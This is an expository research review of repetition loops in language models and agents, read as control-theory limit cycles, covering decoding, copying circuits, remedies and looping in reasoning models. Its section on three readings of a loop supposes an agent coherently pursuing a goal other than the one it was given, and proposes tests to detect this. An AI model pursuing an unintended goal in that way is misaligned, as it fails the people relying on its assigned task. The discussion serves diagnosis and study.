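# Repetition Loops and Stuck Cycles in Language Models and Agents, Read as Limit Cycles

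## What a limit cycle is and how a language model can enter one

A language model continues text by predicting what comes next, adding the prediction to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text. Sometimes it gets stuck and writes the same sentence over and over until the program running it cuts the output off. Agents, which are models run in a loop to choose actions based on the results of earlier ones, get stuck in a similar way. They keep clicking the same link, or walking into the same wall in a game, long after the action has stopped helping.

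In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with holding a temperature, a speed or a course, a limit cycle is an oscillation that sustains itself. The term seems to fit language models, because a model that reads its own output is a feedback system in the engineering sense. It's less clear what a loop reveals about the system's aim. A repeating agent may have lost control of its task, meaning that it fails to bring the task to the intended result. Or it may be successfully pursuing some other result, which can look identical from outside.

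### The vocabulary, with a thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 °C switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. The heater changes the temperature, and the temperature determines what the heater does next. This is a *feedback loop*, an arrangement in which a system's output becomes part of its next input. The 20 degrees is the *set point*, the value that designers build or train a controller to hold, or the result they mean it to reach. The *state* is everything that determines, or sets the odds of, what the system does next. Here it includes the heater's own temperature as well as the room's, because a room at 20 degrees is about to get warmer if the heater is hot and cooler if it is cold.

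Radiators respond slowly, so after the thermostat switches off, the radiator keeps giving out heat and the room warms to 21 degrees. By the time the radiator has heated up again, the room has dropped to 19. This repeats, and engineers call it hunting. A room that starts at 12 or 27 degrees ends up in the same swing between 19 and 21. A *limit cycle* is a repeating sequence of states that nearby trajectories approach, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system ends up in it.

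A *fixed point* is a state that the system's rule maps to itself. A room whose heater can run at part power may settle at the temperature where the heat coming in equals the heat leaking out, and stay there. A displaced resting point is a fixed point at the wrong value, as when a lamp next to the sensor keeps the room steady at 17 degrees. Divergence is an error that keeps growing, as when someone wires the thermostat backwards and it heats a room that is already too hot.

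### How a model generates text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *context* is the text a model reads before producing the next token, including its own earlier output, and for a language model the context is the state. The model gives each token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

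$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The *temperature* $T$ controls how random the choice of the next token is. Lowering it widens the gap in probability between likely and unlikely tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, so a temperature of zero means always choosing that token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

Once the program has a token, it appends it to the context and runs the model again. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes, in terms of control theory, a truncation step that drops the oldest tokens when the text exceeds this limit. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and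 a window of 1,024.

Pakniyat models an agent as a system that switches between two modes. In the first, the model generates text until it emits an action or a tool call. In the second, generation stops while an outside program carries out the action, and it resumes once the result is in the context. The context no longer holds the whole state, because the game, file system or website has a state of its own. An agent can therefore send the same command from the same context and get a different answer.

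### Why a deterministic rule must repeat

With greedy decoding and a fixed-length context window, a model is a deterministic rule on a finite set of states, so its sequence of states must eventually repeat. If there are $N$ possible states, applying the rule $N$ times from $s_0$ produces $N+1$ states, $s_0$ to $s_N$, so two of them must be the same, say $s_i = s_j$ with $i < j$. The next state depends only on the current one, so $s_{i+1} = s_{j+1}$, $s_{i+2} = s_{j+2}$, and so on. From $s_i$ onward, the sequence repeats every $j-i$ steps. Pakniyat states the result for language models as a proposition that greedy generation on a truncated context is ultimately periodic, meaning that it becomes periodic after finitely many steps.

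A model with three tokens (A, B and C) and a two-token window is small enough to write out in full. It has 3 × 3 = 9 states, and one possible greedy rule goes like this:

| Window | Next token | New window | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | B | AB | ABCABC… |
| AB | C | BC | ABCABC… |
| AC | B | CB | BBBB… |
| BA | A | AA | ABCABC… |
| BB | B | BB | BBBB… |
| BC | A | CA | ABCABC… |
| CA | B | AB | ABCABC… |
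| CB | B | BB | BBBB… |
| CC | A | CA | ABCABC… |

From BA the text runs BAABCABCABC…, reaching a cycle of three states after two steps. From AC it runs ACBBBB…, which ends in a fixed point. Six of the nine windows lie in the basin of the cycle and three in the basin of the fixed point. The letter B alone doesn't determine what follows. After AB comes C, but after BB comes another B. Because the state is the whole window, a loop is certain only when the whole window repeats, not just one word.

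The longest period this toy model allows is nine. A different rule, which produces AABACBBCC over and over, passes through all nine windows before repeating any.

The same argument is of little use for a real model. GPT-2 has $50{,}257^{1024}$ possible full windows, or about $10^{4814}$, and the proof guarantees a repeat only within roughly that many tokens, which is more than any computer will ever write. Even if the rule assigned a next token to each window at random, the text would typically run for about the square root of that number, $10^{2407}$ tokens, before a window repeated. Yet Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls the repetition loop the best-known pathology of text generation, and studied such loops in GPT-2 on an ordinary laptop. Finiteness can't explain loops that appear so soon, so they must come from something more specific in how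 trained models continue text.

The proof also assumes that generation continues, but most models can emit an end marker, at which the program stops. It also assumes that greedy decoding is deterministic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this is true only while the weights, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment all stay fixed. A tiny rounding difference between two machines can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model selects, and so change the text that follows.

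### Sampling, and contexts that keep growing

Many deployed systems draw the next token at random from the model's probabilities instead of decoding greedily, so the next state depends on both the current state and chance. This makes the process a Markov chain. The formula above never gives any token a probability of zero, so every step of a loop carries some chance of leaving it. Because there are finitely many windows, there is a smallest such chance, $p$. The probability of still being in the loop after $n$ steps is at most $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The chain therefore eventually leaves any loop, though it may return.

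*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves the stronger result that such a chain has exactly one long-run distribution over states, whatever the prompt was. Taken literally, this means that sampling never gets stuck in a loop permanently and that the prompt's influence eventually fades.

The chain can take a very long time to reach its long-run distribution, however. The same paper trains a small GPT-like model on a string of 40 binary digits, with a context window of three digits. The model has 14 states, counting the shorter contexts at the start. The chain reached its long-run distribution in 30 steps at temperature 2 and in about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it still had not reached it after a million steps.

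Farid quantifies the effect of temperature using an analogy from physics, in which a particle trapped in a well escapes when random noise lifts it over the barrier. The barrier here is the gap $\Delta$ between the logit of the token that continues the loop and the logit of its best competitor. By the probability formula, the competitor is $e^{-\Delta/T}$ times as likely as the repeated token. If the repeated token has nearly all the probability, then the expected number of escapes over $N$ tokens is about $N e^{-\Delta/T}$, which reaches one when $T \approx \Delta / \ln N$. A longer generation can therefore leave a loop at a lower temperature, but because the dependence on length is logarithmic, going from a thousand tokens to a million only halves the temperature needed.

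Common settings also remove the guarantee. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, say 90 percent. If the repeated token alone has 95 percent, it is the only one kept, and sampling is the same as greedy decoding for as long as a single token reaches the threshold at each step.

Recent models often have context windows far longer than the text they produce, so the window never fills. The context grows by one token at every step, and no earlier state returns. For example, a context with six copies of a sentence is a different state from one with five. The output can still repeat exactly, so Farid treats statements about loops as statements about the most recent tokens only.

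This matters because neither proof applies to a growing context. With greedy decoding, a model could in principle write seven copies of a sentence and then move on. With sampling, it might never leave the loop. Suppose the chance of leaving is 10 percent at the first repetition and halves with each further copy. These chances add up to at most 20 percent, so the model stays in the loop forever at least 80 percent of the time. Whether it is sure to leave eventually depends on whether the barrier keeps rising. In GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models, Farid measured a barrier that rises as the loop goes on and then levels off. If it stays level, the chance of leaving stops shrinking and the model eventually leaves.

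### Where the term fits loosely

*C21 Nonlinear Systems*, the Oxford lecture notes of Margellos (2025), defines a periodic orbit as any solution that returns to its earlier values after a fixed time. A limit cycle is a periodic orbit that is not just a resting point and is also isolated, which means that some neighborhood around it contains no other periodic orbit. An ideal frictionless oscillator repeats its motion but has no limit cycle, because if it starts slightly further out, it follows a slightly larger circle forever. The Van der Pol oscillator, a model of old vacuum-tube circuits, does have a limit cycle. From each of the four starting states plotted in the notes, the trajectory winds onto the same closed curve.

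A language model resembles both a frictionless oscillator and a system with a limit cycle. Even the nine-state example had two possible endings, and the starting window determined which one it reached. GPT-2 has an enormous number of possible loops, and the prompt largely determines which one the text falls into, if any. This dependence on the starting point resembles the frictionless oscillator. Unlike that oscillator's cycles, though, a model's loops can attract. Different openings may lead into the same loop, and changing a word may not break it.

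"Isolated" is also hard to apply because it requires a measure of distance between states, and text has no built-in one. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, measures distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but acknowledges that the process doesn't run in the embedding space. The classical stability theorems assume a smoothness that nobody can verify for a prompt and a model.

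Ordinary decoding feeds a single token back into the model. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) instead feeds back a blend of the likely tokens, which makes the system smooth. The standard theory then applies, and the system has periodic orbits that correspond to readable text. However, these orbits are not the loops of ordinary decoding. One of them alternates between "is" and "it", which was not a greedy loop anywhere in the range of settings examined. This orbit exists only because the blend includes competing words that greedy decoding would discard.

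So the strict definition doesn't carry over, and we need a working one. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two-step cycles when a model paraphrases its own paraphrases. It uses "limit cycle" to mean a closed loop of states that recurs periodically and to which the system returns after small disturbances. This is looser than Margellos's definition, but repeated output alone isn't enough to show that it has been met, because someone also has to disturb the loop and check that the system returns to it.

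### Two kinds of feedback that keep a loop going

A loop can sustain itself in two different ways. One is *self-reinforcement*, in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes this as positive feedback that greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, cannot escape. The pattern persists because it is already in the context, and the mechanism involves no target.

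*Corrective oscillation* is a cycle kept going by repeated attempts to remove an error that each attempt recreates. The standard example is a hunting thermostat, which repeatedly overshoots its set point in both directions. The same thing happens when a programmer's fix for one bug brings back another, and the fix for that one brings back the first. The oscillation requires a set point, because without one there would be no error to correct.

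The second idea goes back to wartime work that Wiener describes in *Cybernetics*. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on predicting aircraft paths for anti-aircraft guns, and had come to think that voluntary movement depends on feedback. They knew that if the feedback in a ship's steering engine is too abrupt, the engine overshoots one way, then the other, until it oscillates wildly. If people control their hands in a similar way, some illness should produce the same fault. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who immediately told them about a well-known condition called purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum.

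*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes a patient who shows no obvious disturbance at rest. When asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, he swings it back and forth, more widely the closer it gets, until the water spills. The paper compares him to a machine that steers toward a moving light. The machine overshoots, which produces a stronger signal that turns it back, and it overshoots again by more. The paper diagnoses feedback with too little damping to absorb the overshoot. On this account, the patient never stops trying to drink. Each swing is an attempt to correct the previous one, and the disorder appears only because he has a goal to reach.

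The match with limit cycles is imperfect. The swings in the 1943 paper grow, so strictly they diverge, at least until the length of the arm limits them. Rosenblueth and colleagues also note that badly damped feedback, which should oppose the error, turns positive at certain frequencies. A correction that arrives late enough adds to the error. The two mechanisms therefore overlap somewhat, but only corrective oscillation needs a signal about how far off the goal is.

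### Three readings of a loop, and four tests

The 1943 paper also supplies examples for three readings of a loop. On the *lost control* reading, the system still has its assigned goal but fails to steer toward it, like the patient with the glass. On the *another goal* reading, the loop is coherent off-target behavior, in which the system competently and adaptably pursues a result other than the intended one. Rosenblueth and colleagues cite the target-seeking torpedo as a machine with a purpose of its own, and a torpedo that homes in on the wrong ship would fit this reading. On the *no goal* reading, the loop is like their clock, whose movement is orderly but not directed toward any final condition. A text loop sustained by self-reinforcement alone seems to fit this last reading.

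"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and calls this definition vague. Observing a loop does little to make the definition more precise, because the same log can fit all three readings. Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness, but four simple interventions already distinguish many cases.

| Test | Lost control | Another goal | No goal |
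|---|---|---|---|
| Block the repeated action | Tries other ways to the assigned result | Finds another way to the other result | Repeats the blocked action, or drifts into something unrelated |
| Change what is rewarded | Still aims at the task, still fails | Moves to whatever now pays | No systematic shift toward what now pays |
| Nudge the state | Corrects toward the set point and overshoots again | Resumes its pursuit from the new position | Falls back into the old pattern, or into a different one |
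| Bring about the supposed target | Stops | Carries on past the assigned target | Carries on |

Each of these tests has drawbacks. Changing the reward usually means retraining, because a model with fixed weights has no access to the reward that shaped it, and retraining can alter much else. The nudge, a deliberate small change to the state that dynamicists call a *perturbation*, is the right test for whether a loop is a limit cycle but a poor one for goals, since a clock has no goals and also keeps ticking after a knock. The useful evidence is how the system returns, whether by the same steps as before or by new ones that suit its new position.

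The last test requires someone to put the whole system at rest at the target, as one might hold the glass to the patient's lips. Passing through the target doesn't count. A room with a hunting thermostat passes through 20 degrees twice in every cycle without stopping, because the radiator is hot on the way up and cold on the way down.

Language models are harder to test than thermostats because almost any intervention on an agent adds text to its context, and new text can end a self-reinforcing loop simply by being different. If an agent changes course after reading that its action is unavailable, it may be looking for another route to its goal, or the error message may just have interrupted the loop. A fair test therefore needs a comparison run in which the agent receives an irrelevant message of similar length while the action is still available.

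## Sentences repeated word for word in generated text

In February 2019, OpenAI published a fluent news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which its model GPT-2 had written with some randomness in the choice of each word. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave a version of GPT-2 an opening about the same unicorns but replaced the random choice with beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at once and looks for the one with the highest total probability. The model wrote the name of a Mexican university, then repeated it again and again.

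This was puzzling because training pushes a model to give high probability to text that people wrote, so one might expect the most probable continuation to be the most human one. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages, producing 5,000 texts of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted a text as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

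| Source of the text | Stuck repeating | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 continuations | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, expressed as the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing among at each step. Human writing scores about 12 and greedy text 1.5, so text that maximizes probability is far more predictable than what people write. Sampling from all tokens avoids loops but picks so many unlikely words that the text becomes incoherent. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, comes close to the human figures for both perplexity and repetition.

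The figure for beam search understates its tendency to repeat, because wider beams produce shorter texts with less room to repeat. With a beam of 64 or more continuations, GPT-2 ended the unicorn story immediately after the prompt.

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the gap exists because people avoid stating the obvious. Human text therefore rarely stays predictable for long, and a model that predicts one word at a time has trouble capturing this. If so, training larger models in the same way is unlikely to solve the problem.

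### How a repeated sentence becomes more probable

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that the probability of a phrase rises with each repetition. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this systematically. Their example is "I love oranges. I love oranges." They compare the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. Both follow "I love", but the second time, the context already contains the whole sentence.

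They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and pasted 100 copies of each into the context of a 750-million-parameter model. Because they supplied the copies, they could test any sentence, not just the ones the model gets stuck on.

When a sentence had appeared once before, more than 90 percent of its tokens were more probable than they were the first time. Their average probability kept rising with further copies and then leveled off. This happened even with the random strings, one of which contains the words "backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine".

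Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster and further in probability. This makes greedy decoding prone to loops, because it tends to produce probable sentences, which reinforce themselves most. The model can't simply be imitating loops in its training text, since only about 0.02 percent of the sentences in that Wikipedia collection repeat the one before.

### When a loop becomes inescapable

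Suppose a program samples from all tokens and the text has entered a loop. Let $e_k$ be the chance of leaving on the $k$-th repeat. The chance of never leaving is the chance of staying every time:

$$P(\text{never leaves}) = \prod_{k=1}^{\infty} (1 - e_k)$$

Self-reinforcement makes $e_k$ shrink. If no $e_k$ equals one, the product is above zero exactly when the $e_k$ shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

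If $e_k = 1/2^k$, the sum is one and the product is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.29, so about 29 percent of runs never leave the loop. If $e_k = 1/(k+1)$, the product is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, and neighboring terms cancel to leave $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ repeats. This goes to zero, so every run eventually leaves. Half leave at the first opportunity, but one in a thousand is still in the loop after 999 repeats. The expected number of repeats is the sum of the chances of surviving each one, ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which is infinite.

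If the probabilities level off below one, as Xu and colleagues' curves suggest, then $e_k$ settles at a constant $e$ and the loop lasts about $1/e$ more repeats. For a 20-token sentence whose tokens each have probability 0.99, $e$ is about 18 percent and the loop ends after five or six repeats. At 0.9999, the loop lasts about 500 repeats, or 10,000 tokens. But a hundred copies can't show whether a curve has stopped rising or is still rising slowly, which determines whether the loop can last forever.

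GPT-2's finite context window of 1,024 tokens holds about 51 copies of a 20-token sentence. After that, each new copy pushes out an old one, so the window holds the same text after every repeat and the chance of leaving the loop, $e_k$, stops changing. If that constant chance is above zero, the model is certain to leave eventually, though the wait may be too long to help in practice. Once the window is full, the remaining wait averages 52 repeats with $e_k = 1/(k+1)$, but $2^{51}$, or about two thousand trillion, with $e_k = 1/2^k$.

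With greedy decoding, a window full of copies makes the loop permanent. Nucleus sampling can make it permanent before the window fills, because $e_k$ is exactly zero once every token in the sentence has a probability above the threshold.

So nucleus sampling must keep repetition low mainly by preventing texts from entering loops. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampled sentences start out less probable and therefore reinforce themselves less. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) also focuses on how loops start. It locates the point where a text's first loop begins and reports that correcting two tokens there can disrupt the loop.

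### The parts of a model that copy

The models in these experiments are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network made up of units called neurons.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that complete patterns. If the context contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an *induction head* makes B more likely. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains this as a circuit of two heads. With "I love oranges. I love", it works roughly like this:

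1. A head in an earlier layer links each token to the one before it, so the position of "oranges" now carries a trace of "love".
2. At the final "love", the induction head searches for positions with that trace and finds "oranges".
3. It copies "oranges" forward and raises its logit.

If the model then writes "oranges", the context contains one more example of the pattern, and the next search can find it in two places. The circuit doesn't depend on what the words mean, which fits the result with random strings.

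The same circuit is useful for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which involves finding a pattern and continuing it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in several models that were predicting artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

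In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that take part in loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the loop with its average over the first 30 tokens of the loop. A small number of neurons became much more active. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the top four grew more active as the loop went on. The last layer had the most of these *repetition neurons*, and a second cluster appeared around the middle layers.

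Setting these neurons to zero when a loop was about to begin cut the number of looping texts by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. Turning them up in normal text caused loops. In one case, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sink drains. It finished its sentence, then copied sentences from before the intervention. That looks more like copying than a general breakdown, although turning up random neurons also caused many loops.

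A *feature* is a pattern of activity across many neurons that often corresponds to a recognizable concept. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) identifies features associated with repetition. Activating them increased repetition, and deactivating them reduced it.

If loops and in-context learning rely on the same components, removing the components behind one should impair the other. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested this on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. The model saw ten labeled examples and had to decide whether a new sequence, such as XHXH, followed a certain pattern. The table gives the drop in the share of patterned sequences that the model labeled correctly, across five such tasks.

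| What they switched off | Drop in correct labels | Effect on looping text |
|---|---|---|
| 31 of 1,024 heads (the strongest induction heads) | 53 to 77 points | Sharp drop |
| 250 repetition neurons in late layers | 38 to 68 points | Up to 40% less |
| 250 repetition neurons in middle layers | 2 to 7 points | Some reduction |

The drops in the first two rows somewhat overstate the damage. Without its induction heads, the model got better at labeling sequences that had no pattern, so it may partly have switched to answering "no pattern" more often. But the middle-layer result suggests the trade-off is partly avoidable. Switching off those neurons lowered a standard measure of translation quality by at most about one point, compared with up to 12 points for the late-layer neurons.

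Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30 percent of the repetition to the neurons they found and don't identify the cause of the rest.

### Whether all loops work the same way

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, made the same model produce the same loop in two ways. In the natural condition, they gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and let greedy decoding run until it looped. In the copying condition, they gave the model the repeated sentence from each of those loops twice, with no other context.

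The model produced the same output in both conditions, but its internal activity differed. After natural prompts, the model gave the looping tokens high probability from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. In the copying condition, the probabilities started low and rose sharply at about the second repeat, and a few heads made most of the contribution. Part of the difference in probability comes from the design, since the natural prompts were selected because they lead to loops.

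Two heads were active in both conditions. In natural loops they peaked abruptly around the second repeat, when the context first contained two copies to match. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than copying may start a natural loop and that copying then contributes to it. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which studies models that transcribe scanned documents, likewise concludes that degenerate text has no single root cause.

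Mahaut and Franzon also disturbed the loops with nucleus sampling. In the copying condition, where the prompt contained several copies of a sentence, the loops mostly came back word for word, even at high thresholds. Natural prompts still led to repetition, but often of a different sentence. The working definition of a limit cycle requires a return to the same loop after a small disturbance, so the copying loops qualify but many of the natural ones do not. Natural prompts seem to allow many possible cycles, and a small disturbance is enough to move the text from one to another.

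### What training text contributes

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted each of five text collections by how often word pairs recurred within a passage, divided each collection into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

Repetitive text may differ from other text in many ways, so the correlation alone doesn't prove much. Li and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention during training, so it had to predict words without relying on them. The share of repeated word pairs in its output fell from 47 to 10 percent. When they hid the same number of random tokens instead, the share was 38 percent. In human text, it was about 4 percent.

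However, perplexity on real text rose from 22 to 28, so the model became worse at predicting what people write. Repetition is informative because an article about generals, for example, is likely to mention generals again. When Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions of such topic words from an ordinary GPT-2, it predicted the later ones less well. This explains how a model can learn to loop from text that contains almost no loops. It learns to copy names and topics because they recur in ordinary writing, and greedy decoding then extends the copying to whole sentences.

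### Remedies and their costs

Sampling is the simplest remedy, but randomness is unwelcome when a question has one right answer. *CTRL* (2019) therefore proposed choosing almost greedily while lowering the score of every token that has already appeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common version of this *repetition penalty*, in which a token with logit $z$ that is already in the text gets

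$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z > 0 \\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

with $\theta$ usually between 1.1 and 1.3.

This formula has a flaw in that adding the same number to every logit changes the penalty's effect, even though it leaves the model's original probabilities unchanged. Suppose a repeated token has logit 2 and its rival has 1. With $\theta = 1.2$, the repeated token falls to 1.67 and still wins. If the logits are 102 and 101, the repeated token falls to 85, far below its rival's 101. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) studies this problem in models with up to 7 billion parameters. It also studies the damage the penalty does to code and structured data, where brackets and field names have to recur. Penalties that subtract from the logit do not have this flaw.

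Two common versions subtract from a token's score. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once the token has appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time it appears. A presence penalty fails to break a loop if the gap between the repeated token's score and the next-highest score is larger than the penalty, and self-reinforcement widens that gap. A frequency penalty keeps growing after the gap has leveled off, so it should eventually break any such loop. But in a long document, it also builds up on common words such as "the".

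*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) shows that an excessive repetition penalty can damage output. At a penalty of 1.15, repetition fell in several cases and code generation was unaffected. At 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax, and the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". The paper's alternative is to edit a few of the model's weights, which requires no penalty.

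Retraining goes further. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, add a term to the training loss that punishes the model for giving probability to unwanted tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

$C$ is the set of unwanted tokens. In one stage, it contains the earlier tokens of the passage, except the correct next token. In another, the model generates its own continuations and the loss penalizes tokens in phrases that repeat. Training with both stages reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences in greedily decoded text from 44 to 6 percent, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. The share in human text is 0.6 percent. When both models used beam search, human raters preferred the retrained model to the original in 82 percent of comparisons.

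Unlikelihood training made loops rarer, but Xu and colleagues found two weaknesses in it. The retrained model's text often had little to do with the prompt. The training also hadn't reversed the feedback behind the loops, because when they pasted in repeated sentences, the probabilities still rose with each copy.

Their own method, DITTO, targets the feedback directly by training the model on sentences repeated many times, with a loss that is lowest when each copy is half as probable as the one before. In the escape calculation, $e_k$ now rises with each repeat. Greedy text from this model contained more repeated four-word sequences than text from the unlikelihood model (22 percent against 8), but the model's perplexity improved and raters preferred its text in 65 percent of comparisons. The training has to cover long runs, because when Xu and colleagues used repeated sequences of only 150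 tokens, the probabilities began to climb again in longer ones.

### How common such loops are now

In base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, greedy decoding still leads to loops most of the time. Mahaut and Franzon measured loop rates between 82 and 99 percent in Pythia models, with the smallest model looping most. In Meta's OPT models, Li and colleagues saw repetition fall sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and then more slowly, and even the 66-billion-parameter model repeated a lot.

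Instruction training seems to help more, depending on its content. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a varied set of instructions and answers, the share of repeated word pairs in its output fell from 48 to 15 percent. When they instead used instructions they had built from Wikipedia text, which was more repetitive, the share rose to 54 percent. *LZ Penalty* (2025) reports that frontier chat models mostly no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding.

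Loops still occur, however. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* documents them in models with up to 31 billion parameters. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that repeated statements are common in models that reason at length before answering, but negligible in other models.

The software that runs a model also affects how often it loops. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B with greedy decoding and identical weights in two programs. One produced loops in 13 percent of conversations and the other in under 1 percent. A loop rate therefore describes a model together with its decoding method and the program that runs it.

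### Whether a repeated sentence needs a goal

Xu and colleagues' random strings are the best evidence that a model does not repeat sentences to achieve something. If it did, the content of the sentence should matter, yet repeating a string of unrelated words also makes further repetition more likely. After a disturbance, the text falls back into the old loop or into a different one, with no sign of working toward a result the loops share, which also fits the *no goal* reading.

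Unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, so repetition would fall whether or not the model had a goal. The results therefore can't distinguish between the readings, even if the training is treated as a change in reward.

The most plausible goal for a looping system is to produce probable text, but greedy decoding loops without comparing whole continuations for probability. Looping text is extremely probable, so the system may be succeeding at that goal and failing only by human standards. This partly fits beam search, which does compare whole continuations. When Holtzman and colleagues gave it more continuations to compare, it stopped looping and ended the story at once, which was more probable still. But engineers built that goal into the search program. Greedy decoding compares only options for the next token, yet it loops far more often. It needs only a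 sentence in the context and a mechanism that makes each copy more probable than the last.

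## Reasoning models that repeat the same step

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Better instruction training had made loops rare in chat models, but they returned with reasoning models, and most companies that release these models advise running them at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. These loops are more informative than loops in free text because the model has a problem to solve, so researchers can check whether the repeated step helped and whether another model would have found a better one.

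### How often they loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

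All nine models looped at low temperature, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Several were made by *distillation*, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate text written by a larger teacher. DeepSeek made the first family below by training Qwen models on output from its large model R1. QwQ-32B is the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Looping responses to AIME problems, greedy decoding | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
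|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 76% (1.5B) | 49% (7B) | 37% (32B) |
| OpenThinker3 students and QwQ-32B teacher | 30% (1.5B) | 10% (7B) | 4% (32B) |

The criterion is strict to exclude harmless repetition. When Pipis and colleagues counted any 10-token sequence that occurred ten times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4 to 49 percent, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a calculation that kept using the same algebraic expression. However, the strict criterion misses loops in which the wording changes. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026), a paper about speeding up generation, reports that 9.2 percent of problems ran to 16,000 tokens or more with greedy decoding, against 3.2 percent with sampling. In most of the 46 long greedy runs, the model repeatedly checked its own work in new words, and only 5 of the runs had much word-for-word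 repetition near the end.

Most models also looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each exam by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared loops on the easiest and hardest thirds under greedy decoding. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51 percent of responses to hard problems and 13 percent of those to easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often found the answer and then kept announcing that they would give it, with lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", so easy problems gave them more opportunities to loop.

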